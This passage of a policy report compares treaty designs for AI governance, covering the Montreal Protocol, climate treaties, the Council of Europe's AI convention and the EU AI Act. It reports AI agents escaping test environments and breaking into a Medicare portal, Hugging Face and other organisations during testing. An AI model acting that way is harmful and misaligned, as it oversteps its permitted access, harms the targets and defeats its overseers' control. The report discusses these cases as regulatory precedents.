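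This power did not extend to chemicals outside the lists, so the parties have relied on amendments for those. A United Nations handbook on the protocol shows that the adjustments the parties made in Copenhagen in 1992 bound all of them, while the London amendment of 1990 bound only those that ratified it. In 2016 the parties needed another amendment, for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted HFCs as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

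Under the original text of the Montreal Protocol, the 50 per cent cut due in 1998 would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Parties that wanted weaker limits had to win a vote, and deadlock left the stricter rule in place. This voting rule deserves more attention from people who draft AI treaties.

#### Why it worked

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. Another common explanation is that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements.

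Some of the reductions might have happened without a treaty. The protocol's preamble notes that governments had already taken national and regional measures against some CFCs. This fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues that states often promise what they would do anyway. Their argument is less convincing for the later phase-out, which went far beyond the 1987 promises. In Barrett's terms, cheap substitutes reduce the cost of restraint, *c*. Once *c* falls below a state's own benefit from its restraint, *d*, the state gains by acting alone. Trade limits and finance are then needed only for states whose cost still exceeds their benefit. Since all these conditions were present in one treaty, we cannot tell from its history how much each contributed.

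Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no close equivalent of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A refrigerator can use a different coolant and still keep food cold, whereas buyers of a frontier model want the capability itself, which can be the source of the danger. A less capable model would be adequate for many tasks, but not for a government or company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI develops faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately.

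### Climate and tobacco: slower second steps

The UN climate convention of 1992 contained no binding emission cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them, but it set targets only for developed states and only for 2008 to 2012, as Morgenstern explained in *One, Two or One and a Half Protocols?* (2009).

Kyoto also had a weighted rule for entry into force. At least 55 parties to the convention had to ratify the protocol, including developed states that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The remaining states could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which accounted for about 17 per cent, so Russia could decide whether the protocol took effect. It ratified in late 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February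 2005.

The same kind of entry-into-force rule worked well for ozone but badly for climate. The largest emitter could still refuse to join, and once it did, another state could block the treaty by refusing too. An AI treaty that required states with 55 per cent of frontier computing power to join could not enter into force if one state with more than 45 per cent stayed out. A lower threshold could let the treaty enter into force without that state, but its membership would matter most.

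Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party sets its own contribution to cutting emissions and submits a new one every five years. The agreement requires parties to prepare and report their contributions, but not to achieve them. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions. It met those conditions in less than a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven. Both belong to the same framework, which suggests that the speed of ratification depends more on how strict the duties are and who bears them than on the framework form.

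Results on climate have been much weaker than on ozone. Global greenhouse gas emissions are well above 1992 levels. Most of the states that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, but the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc had already made some of the targets easy. Villalobos and Maas cite a 2021 review by Isak Stoddard and others, which discusses how the convention's lack of concrete duties may have contributed to the delay in cutting emissions. The convention's effect is hard to measure because nobody knows what emissions would have been without it. Cutting fossil fuels also costs far more than replacing CFCs did, so stricter wording in 1992 might have kept more states out.

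Villalobos and Maas compare how long protocols took to enter into force after their parent conventions. The table uses their figures and adds the tobacco protocol.

| Framework convention | In force | Later agreement | In force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1988 | Montreal Protocol | 1989 | Under 4 months |
| Biodiversity | 1993 | Cartagena Protocol | 2003 | 10 years |
| Biodiversity | 1993 | Nagoya Protocol | 2014 | 21 years |
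| Climate | 1994 | Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 11 years |
| Climate | 1994 | Paris Agreement | 2016 | 22 years |
| Tobacco | 2005 | Protocol on illicit trade | 2018 | 13 years |

These gaps can make the process look faster or slower than it was. The figure for ozone leaves out the time taken to negotiate and ratify the two treaties. The figure for Paris looks like a single delay of 22 years, although Kyoto came in between. Kyoto was adopted less than four years after the climate convention entered into force, and most of its delay came from ratification. Regional experience was somewhat better. The air pollution convention among UNECE countries entered into force in 1983, and its parties agreed to the 30 per cent cut in sulphur two years later.

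The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is a milder case of delay. States adopted it in 2003 and agreed on its first protocol, against smuggling, only in 2012, but they did not have to wait for the protocol to act on smoking. Some duties in the convention are loose. One article, for instance, lists tax and price policies among the measures a party may take. But the convention also requires each party to introduce, within three years, health warnings that cover at least 30 per cent of the main sides of a packet. A late protocol does less damage if the convention already contains firm duties like this one.

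### Two designs for AI

In 2024 the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, called for a UN framework convention on AI that would draw on the climate convention. It wanted a world conference in 2025 to prepare for negotiations. The only binding framework convention on AI so far came from the Council of Europe, after about two years of negotiation, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Villalobos and Maas want a treaty separate from that one, open to all states, that addresses advanced models more fully.

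Some proponents of a framework convention for AI fear that without one, the world will end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might respond with their own treaty, demanding a share of AI's benefits and strict measures against its risks. A framework convention could cover both safety and benefit sharing in general terms from the start, and leave the difficult details to protocols.

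Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed duties wherever states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. It would prohibit some kinds of AI outright, such as highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods, may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or would be very easy to misuse widely. An existing or new institution would start checking compliance immediately. If states would not accept full verification, the convention could create a basic system that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, possibly by set dates.

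To get states to join and comply, the convention could make access to other members' markets depend on meeting international standards. It could also offer members some of the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers help with civilian nuclear technology.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, present a different design. Their convention would be short, with an objective, principles and a conference of the parties. They suggest leaving other institutions to protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly. They list nine possible subjects for protocols:

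- **Benefits:** wide access to safe AI tools and skills, AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and a fair distribution of the economic gains.
- **Risks:** threats to public safety, concentration of power, manipulation by highly persuasive AI, and military use.
- **Decisions:** legitimate ways to decide on future AI that affects everyone, and a worldwide discussion about AI that might match human abilities or become sentient.

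The protocol on public safety would come early. Its central feature is a four-tier classification of AI systems by the risk of a global catastrophe.

| Assessed risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | A licence under common standards, which could include outside testing and protection against theft of the model |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
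| Unacceptable | No development until adequate safety and control methods exist |

A political council would set the thresholds, with scientific advice from a commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance. The laboratory would develop the systems that nobody else may build, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A core group of states could start the protocol, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it should eventually apply to everyone.

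The tiers would let negotiators agree on a protocol without first agreeing on how AI is likely to develop. If AI advances slowly and methods of controlling it improve, nearly all systems would stay in the two lower tiers. If capabilities grow faster than control, the same protocol would confine the most advanced systems to the laboratory or stop them altogether.

They would have to agree on how to measure risk, though, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are in their infancy. As one reference point, they mention that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Setting such a limit for each AI system would not limit the total risk. If twenty systems each had an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the combined chance would be about one in 500 per year, or 2 per cent over a decade.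 A damaged reactor core is also a much smaller disaster than the ones this protocol is meant to prevent.

The third tier, a joint laboratory, would be the hardest for host states to accept because it would take the most valuable systems away from the companies that hoped to sell them and the governments that hoped to benefit from a national lead. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, let chemical companies stay in business by selling other products.

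### If the second step never comes

The main objection to a framework convention on AI is that states may agree on principles and go no further while companies keep building more capable models. Even for ozone, where the approach succeeded, three years and nine months passed between the convention's adoption and the protocol's entry into force. If costs fell for that long at the yearly rate Ball expects, which is far from certain, a capability that cost $100 million at the start would cost less than $20,000 at the end. By then, a rule aimed at a few rich developers could have thousands of potential targets.

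Villalobos and Maas say that a weak first treaty could also create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Governments might treat its minimum duties as all that anyone can expect of them.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would answer the objection by keeping the convention light and starting on an urgent protocol at once. States did something similar for ozone, signing the protocol before the convention had entered into force. But this approach leaves every firm duty in the protocol, which states can decline to join. Villalobos and Maas would instead put some duties and institutions in the convention itself, so that the parties would have something to enforce even if no protocol followed.

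The Basel Convention of 1989 on trade in hazardous waste is a precedent for the second approach. Its parties accepted detailed rules on shipments at the start and left liability for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, and although too few have ratified it to bring it into force, the rules on shipments still apply.

Agreement is still difficult when the first text contains firm duties. Kyoto's long wait came after its negotiators had finished, when governments had to ratify its targets. An AI convention with equally demanding duties could itself face that wait. Villalobos and Maas try to avoid this by including only duties on which states already agree, but their evidence of agreement is thin. They point to UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. They also see growing support for prohibitions, citing a paper on American and Chinese views,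 the EU AI Act's list of banned practices and an open letter about autonomous weapons. None of these commits the United States or China to give up a kind of frontier model. A ban on systems that plan over longer periods would also need a precise definition, because agents such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal already carry out tasks in many steps.

States may find it easier to agree on undemanding duties, such as incident reporting. If the convention required incident reports and data for a scientific panel from the day it entered into force, the parties would have better information when they negotiated limits. The Montreal Protocol likewise required each party to report its 1986 figures for ozone-depleting substances within three months of joining.

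The convention would also have to keep up with technical change. Binder writes in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that treaties tend to "freeze" the law when they are adopted. One remedy is to let the conference of the parties make binding rules, a power that several large environmental treaties already grant, according to the legal scholar Germelmann. How well this works depends on whether states can opt out. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 chemicals, and its parties later added others. At one count, China had accepted 11 of 20 additions, India eight and Australia none. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, no party could opt out of an adjustment.

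States that host frontier developers would be reluctant to give such power to a conference that could outvote them. The ozone parties faced a similar problem between rich and poor countries, and eventually required the two-thirds majority to include majorities of both the developing countries entitled to the delay and the other parties. An AI convention could require separate majorities of host states and of all other states. If there were only two hosts, each would have a veto, so the convention could also copy the ozone rule that a scheduled limit applies unless the parties vote to relax it. A host could then block new limits but could not cancel existing ones by itself.

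Even with these safeguards, a government that would refuse to ratify a strict protocol has good reason to refuse a convention that lets others impose the same duties by vote. States accepted this power over ozone when it covered eight named chemicals and they could estimate what a tighter limit would cost. An AI convention could limit the power similarly, for example by letting the parties move a compute threshold only within a range fixed in the text.

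## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The only binding framework convention on AI so far is the Council of Europe's, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but it has not yet entered into force. It has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's power to tighten duties by vote, and each party decides for itself how to deal with private companies.

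The convention covers almost any AI system, from software that scores welfare applicants to a frontier model, but only where the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no compute threshold or separate rules for general-purpose models.

### How governments negotiated it

Work on the convention began in 2019, when the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces the text from that study to the final version. The feasibility study gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties could be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a framework.

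A second committee began drafting in 2022. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part. The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry among the participants.

The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin concluded from interviews that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the AI Act, which the EU was still writing. It deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

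American officials wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly because an agreement would help the US in its rivalry with China. But Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the officials did not want a treaty to do so first, so they pushed for rules that covered only government uses of AI. Canada, Japan and the UK supported them in asking for flexibility over the private sector.

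The Commission and many EU governments, including those of France and Germany, thought that wide membership mattered more than an ambitious text. A less ambitious text would change little within the EU, because the AI Act would apply there anyway and complying with it would satisfy the convention. Campaign groups such as Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) warned that a treaty without enforceable rights could become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

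The drafts that the negotiators published show how much the text changed. The table draws on Stoyanova's comparison of them.

| Subject | Early drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The same rules as for public authorities | Each state chooses how to address the risks |
| People affected by AI | Specific rights, such as human review of a decision | General duties on states to provide remedies and safeguards |
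| Levels of risk | Three levels, with bans at the top | No levels |
| National supervision | Authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban | "Oversight mechanisms" that each state designs |

Negotiators removed the direct rules for companies and the specific rights in the July 2023 draft, a few months after serious talks began. This timing and GPPi's interviews suggest that they likely dropped the rules for companies to keep the United States and its supporters in. The other changes are harder to explain, because the drafting sessions were confidential and the Council of Europe has not published the states' positions. The link between supervision and bans was already gone by February 2023, before the main negotiations. Civil society groups also blamed the United States for their exclusion from the drafting sessions.

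Negotiators softened the preamble too. One option in the Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 condemned some states' "documented and ongoing" use of AI for repression, often with tools from private companies. The final preamble still opposes repressive uses, but it omits the reference to private companies and the claim that some states already use AI this way.

### What the articles require

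Article 1 requires each party to "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures to carry out the convention. The word "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with the treaty, which can help readers understand it but is not an authoritative interpretation. According to the report, a state's measures may also include non-binding guidance and agreements with industry. A government could therefore join without passing a new law if it judged its existing rules on privacy, discrimination and product safety to be sufficient.

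Measures must also be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and probable the harm is. This gives a state a reason to regulate a dangerous frontier model more strictly than a spell checker. But each state makes its own assessment, so one state could require outside testing of a model while another required nothing, and both could claim to comply.

Articles 6 to 13 contain the principles, which each party must implement in a way that suits its own legal system. Some are worded firmly, such as the requirements that states have measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights (Article 9) and protection of privacy and personal data (Article 11). Even so, the explanatory report makes clear that the convention creates no new human rights. Other articles use verbs that leave states more freedom.

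| Article | Key words | What the state can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 8, transparency and oversight | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | What is "adequate" in each context |
| 10(2), inequality | "measures aimed at overcoming inequalities" | Which measures to take, within its existing duties |
| 12, reliability | "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Whether a measure is appropriate, and which |
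| 13, safe innovation | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Whether to act at all |
| 15(2), telling people they are dealing with AI | "shall seek to ensure" | When notice suits the context |
| 16(1), risk management | "adopt or maintain measures for" | The method and how strict it is |
| 16(2), testing before first use | "require, where appropriate" | Which systems need testing |
| 16(4), bans | "shall assess the need for" | The result of the assessment |
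| 24, reporting | "shall provide a report" | Very little |

Article 16 is the most relevant to frontier AI. It requires each party to have measures, including monitoring and documentation, to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. Each party must also assess whether to ban, suspend or take other measures against uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report advises reserving bans for unacceptable risks and reviewing them so that a state can lift them if the risk falls.

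Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the conference of the parties on how it is applying the convention to public authorities and addressing the risks from private companies. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and propose changes. Its recommendations are not binding, and it has no fixed meeting schedule. Two parties that disagree about whether one of them is complying must settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means they both accept.

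Each party must have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This is one of the convention's firmer duties, but the body oversees the obligations "as given effect by" that party, so if a state has done little to implement the convention, the body has little to check.

The convention is much harder to amend than to leave. An amendment takes effect only after the Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it, so a single party can block it. A party can withdraw at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect three to four months later.

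The convention prohibits reservations, except that federal countries may limit their obligations to fit the division of power between their central government and their states or provinces. Where only the states or provinces can legislate, the central government has to inform them of the convention's provisions and encourage them to act. This could matter if the United States ratified, since its constitution might leave some of the necessary measures to the states.

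### Companies, security and unreleased systems

Article 3 separates government uses of AI from private ones. Each party "shall apply" the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it "shall address" risks and impacts, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must do one or the other, but the explanatory report allows it to use administrative and voluntary measures to do so. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare which option it has chosen, and it can change the declaration at any time.

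The same article has three exclusions:

- **National security:** a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. These activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Research and development:** the convention does not apply to work on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
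- **National defence:** it falls outside the convention entirely, though other international law still applies.

Many frontier models have both civilian and security uses. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian uses of such models. A government could therefore exclude a developer's work for an intelligence agency but not the developer's sales to the public.

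### Who has joined, and what they declared

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the convention, including Australia, had not signed it. No EU country had signed separately.

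As of the October record, only the EU had ratified the convention, at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified the day after the October record, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

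According to the treaty record, the UK and Norway have signed the convention but not ratified it, and France is not listed. Stoyanova also wrote, in an article published in December 2025, that no state had yet ratified it. Some websites give a different status. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, reported that the UK, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

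Three declarations on record concern private companies. In the simplest, Norway promises to apply the convention's principles and obligations to the activities of private actors, without naming a law or limiting the promise to particular activities.

The EU makes the same choice, but for companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do this through the AI Act, supported by other EU laws, so other parties know which law to look at. The EU's declaration covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, but it does not clearly cover a company that trains a model in Europe and offers it only elsewhere.

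Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not say what they would be. Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3 almost exactly, so another party could not use it to check whether Ukraine had kept its promise. Ukraine would have to give details in its first report, due within two years of becoming a party.

Norway's and Ukraine's declarations will have no practical effect until those states ratify and the convention enters into force. The United States and the UK have no recorded declaration on private companies, but both can still make one when they ratify.

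### From training to release: an example

Suppose the convention is in force and a company in a country that is party to it trains a frontier model that is very good at breaking into computers. The company tests the model internally and then sells access to it. It has no government contracts, and the government does not claim that the work concerns national security.

Article 3(3) of the convention excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, so a state that is party to it does not have to license a company's training run, limit its compute or find out that it is happening. Article 13 still calls on the state to enable supervised test environments, but the state can decide that none are appropriate. Article 25(2) also requires the state to share useful information about risks from research with other parties "as appropriate", but it may have nothing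 to share, since no article specifically requires the company to notify it of the run.

It is less clear whether the convention covers training on personal data. Such training might interfere with privacy, but the exception to Article 3(3) refers only to "testing or similar activities", which the convention does not define. Existing privacy law would apply either way.

**Internal testing.** The exclusion usually still applies if the company tests the model on isolated computers. It ends if the test could interfere with human rights, for example because the model has internet access and could break into a hospital's records. The test in which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal would probably have met this condition even if the agent reached no patient records, because the convention requires only the potential for interference.

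The state must then address the risk, and how it does so depends partly on its declaration. Under a declaration like Norway's, it must apply Article 16 to the company, with measures to assess, monitor and document the risk. Under one like Ukraine's, it might accept the company's voluntary promise to keep its tests isolated. Neither declaration specifically obliges the state to warn the country whose hospital the model entered. Parties exchange information only "as appropriate", and the convention encourages but does not require them to include non-parties.

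A developer may also use a model for its own work before selling it. The convention does not specify whether a system is "available for use" under Article 3(3) when only the company's employees can use it. If it is, the research exclusion ends once employees can use the system, possibly months before release. Otherwise, a company could use a dangerous model internally for years, and the convention would apply only to risky tests. The conference could recommend an interpretation, but parties would not have to follow it.

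Once a company releases a model to customers, the research exclusion no longer applies. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters also intended that the design and development of a released system should in principle comply with the convention. The state may therefore have to examine how the company trained the model, though by then it is too late to prevent the training.

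If the state has chosen to apply the convention's obligations to companies, Article 16 requires it to mandate testing before first use "where appropriate". This duty is in tension with the exclusion for unreleased systems. The most sensible reading is that the state can make testing a condition of release without regulating all the earlier research. The state must also consider whether to ban any uses of the model, such as unauthorised attacks on computer networks. If it lets the company sell the model with a filter against hacking requests, the convention gives the other parties no power to overrule it.

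If a customer uses the model to steal medical records, Article 9 requires the state to have measures for holding those responsible accountable. Article 14 requires the state to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only to the extent that its other international obligations require them. Other parties can raise the incident at the conference or ask the state to negotiate. The convention does not let them take the state to court or penalize the company.

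### Criticism of the convention, and the case for it

Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL who took part in the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the text was too broad and had too many caveats to be clear or easy to enforce. She also criticised the exemption for national security and the lighter scrutiny of companies. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

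GPPi expects the convention's treatment of companies and national security to limit its effect. GPPi describes most private-sector activities as exempt. This is slightly too strong, because every party has a binding duty to address the risks from those activities, though the difference may be small in practice for a state that relies on voluntary measures. GPPi also questions the convention's legitimacy because China was absent, the participating states were mostly like-minded and civil society had a limited role.

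Stoyanova agrees that negotiators lowered the level of protection, and she also objects to the drafting. The text refers to "risks", "adverse impacts" and the "potential to interfere" with human rights without explaining how they differ. Some safeguards apply only if a system affects human rights "significantly", although human rights law generally requires a remedy for smaller interferences too. The explanatory report calls for oversight bodies to be independent of government but does not mention independence from companies.

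But she does not think removing the risk levels necessarily weakened the convention. Under the AI Act, a provider can avoid the high-risk category by showing, for example, that its system performs only a "narrow procedural task", whereas the convention has no such category to avoid. This argument is reasonable for a system that helps officials decide asylum claims, where human rights law already covers much of the decision. It is less persuasive for a frontier model with dangerous capabilities, because a regulator needs to know which models to test and what result would prevent their release.

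Stoyanova also thinks the convention's principles could help courts apply existing human rights to AI. The European Court of Human Rights often refers to other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. A judgment could turn a vague principle, such as transparency, into a more precise duty for a member state. Such a judgment would not bind the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

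Another critic, Jimoh, calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". The label suits a treaty that is legally binding but mainly expresses shared values.

The main defence of the convention is that a flexible text attracts more states. GPPi thinks the compromises made the treaty more accessible and more adaptable to new technology, but reduced its likely effect. The signatures support this defence up to a point, since the United States, Japan and Canada might not have signed a treaty that regulated companies directly. But none of the three has ratified the convention. Only the EU has, and it already had stricter rules. Downs and his colleagues would expect this of a shallow agreement, in which states promise what they would do anyway. It is still early, however, since the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention only in May 2024, and the ozone convention took about three and a half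 years from adoption to entry into force.

The preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework, but the accession rules also limit who can join. A state that did not help negotiate the convention can join only by invitation after it enters into force, and every existing party must consent to the invitation. China could therefore join only if no party objected.

Defenders can also point out that states can supplement the convention later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and according to the explanatory report, major changes are expected to take the form of protocols. A protocol could require developers to report dangerous incidents during internal tests or define when a model is available for use. States that wanted stricter rules could adopt such a protocol among themselves without waiting for the rest. But Villalobos and Maas recommend that a global AI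 convention list protocols that the parties must negotiate and set a date for starting, and the Council of Europe's convention does neither.

Military AI would be harder to add to the convention. The convention excludes national defence, which the Council of Europe's Statute also places outside the organisation's remit, so states would probably have to negotiate any rules on military AI elsewhere.

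## The EU AI Act and other regional rules

The EU AI Act is the strongest test so far of whether one region can govern a technology that companies sell worldwide. It sets detailed duties for developers, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine those that breach them. But the developers it most needs to regulate are mostly foreign. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts the EU among the places that host no frontier developer. It sets the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP, which France's Mistral AI has not reached, according to published estimates.

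### Why the EU could pass a detailed law

The AI Act needed no ratification because EU members had already given the EU the power to make law for them. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Council, where national governments vote, approved it unanimously that May. Approval required only a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the Act would have bound even governments that voted against it.

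A member state can leave the AI Act only by leaving the EU and losing its place in the single market, while a party to the Council of Europe's AI convention can withdraw within months and gives up very little.

Courts make it worthwhile to write detailed rules. National courts must apply EU law even where it conflicts with national law, and they can ask the EU's Court of Justice what a provision means. Companies can also challenge the Commission's fines at the Court of Justice. Most treaties have no such court, so each party in effect interprets its own duties.

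The single market also gave EU governments a reason, which had little to do with AI safety, to agree on a common law. Without one, companies might have faced 27 national laws. The United States and China share no such market, so a treaty between them would have to be based on other interests.

The EU can also update the Act more easily than states can amend most treaties. The Commission may change the compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Member states kept control of their own security, and the Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

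### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law firm Freshfields describes this as extraterritorial scope. A developer that offers a model in the EU but has no office in Europe must appoint a representative in the EU whom the regulator can contact.

Training compute initially determines which duties apply. The lower figure in the table comes from Commission guidelines, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, and the higher one comes from the Act.

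| Training compute | How the EU treats the model | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it can generate language | General-purpose | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to carry systemic risk | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft |

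Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A model above the 10²⁵ threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that a company can argue that its model, because of its particular characteristics, does not present such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

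Article 55, which contains the extra duties, leaves a lot undefined, such as what counts as an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before it releases a model with systemic risk. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so companies partly decide how strictly the code restrains them.

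*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The code's rules on incidents are more specific than anything in the Council of Europe's convention. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. OpenAI took 29 days to email Australia after it recorded the Medicare breach. But the report required by the code goes to the AI Office, so a foreign victim would hear of the breach only if the AI Office or the company told them.

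### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office spent that year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which remain its preferred tool. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

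The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. A separate regulation, which entered into force on 10 August, covers how the Commission tests models and runs cases that may lead to fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

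The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had stayed out of the informal talks.

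A company must answer such a request, and the Commission can fine it for false, incomplete or misleading information. The Council of Europe's convention gives its conference of the parties no such power over developers.

Two incidents from the summer then became the first hard cases. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received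 two requests and replied on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator, but developers can release new models in that time.

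The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against frontier developers. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

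### Tests, escapes and internal use

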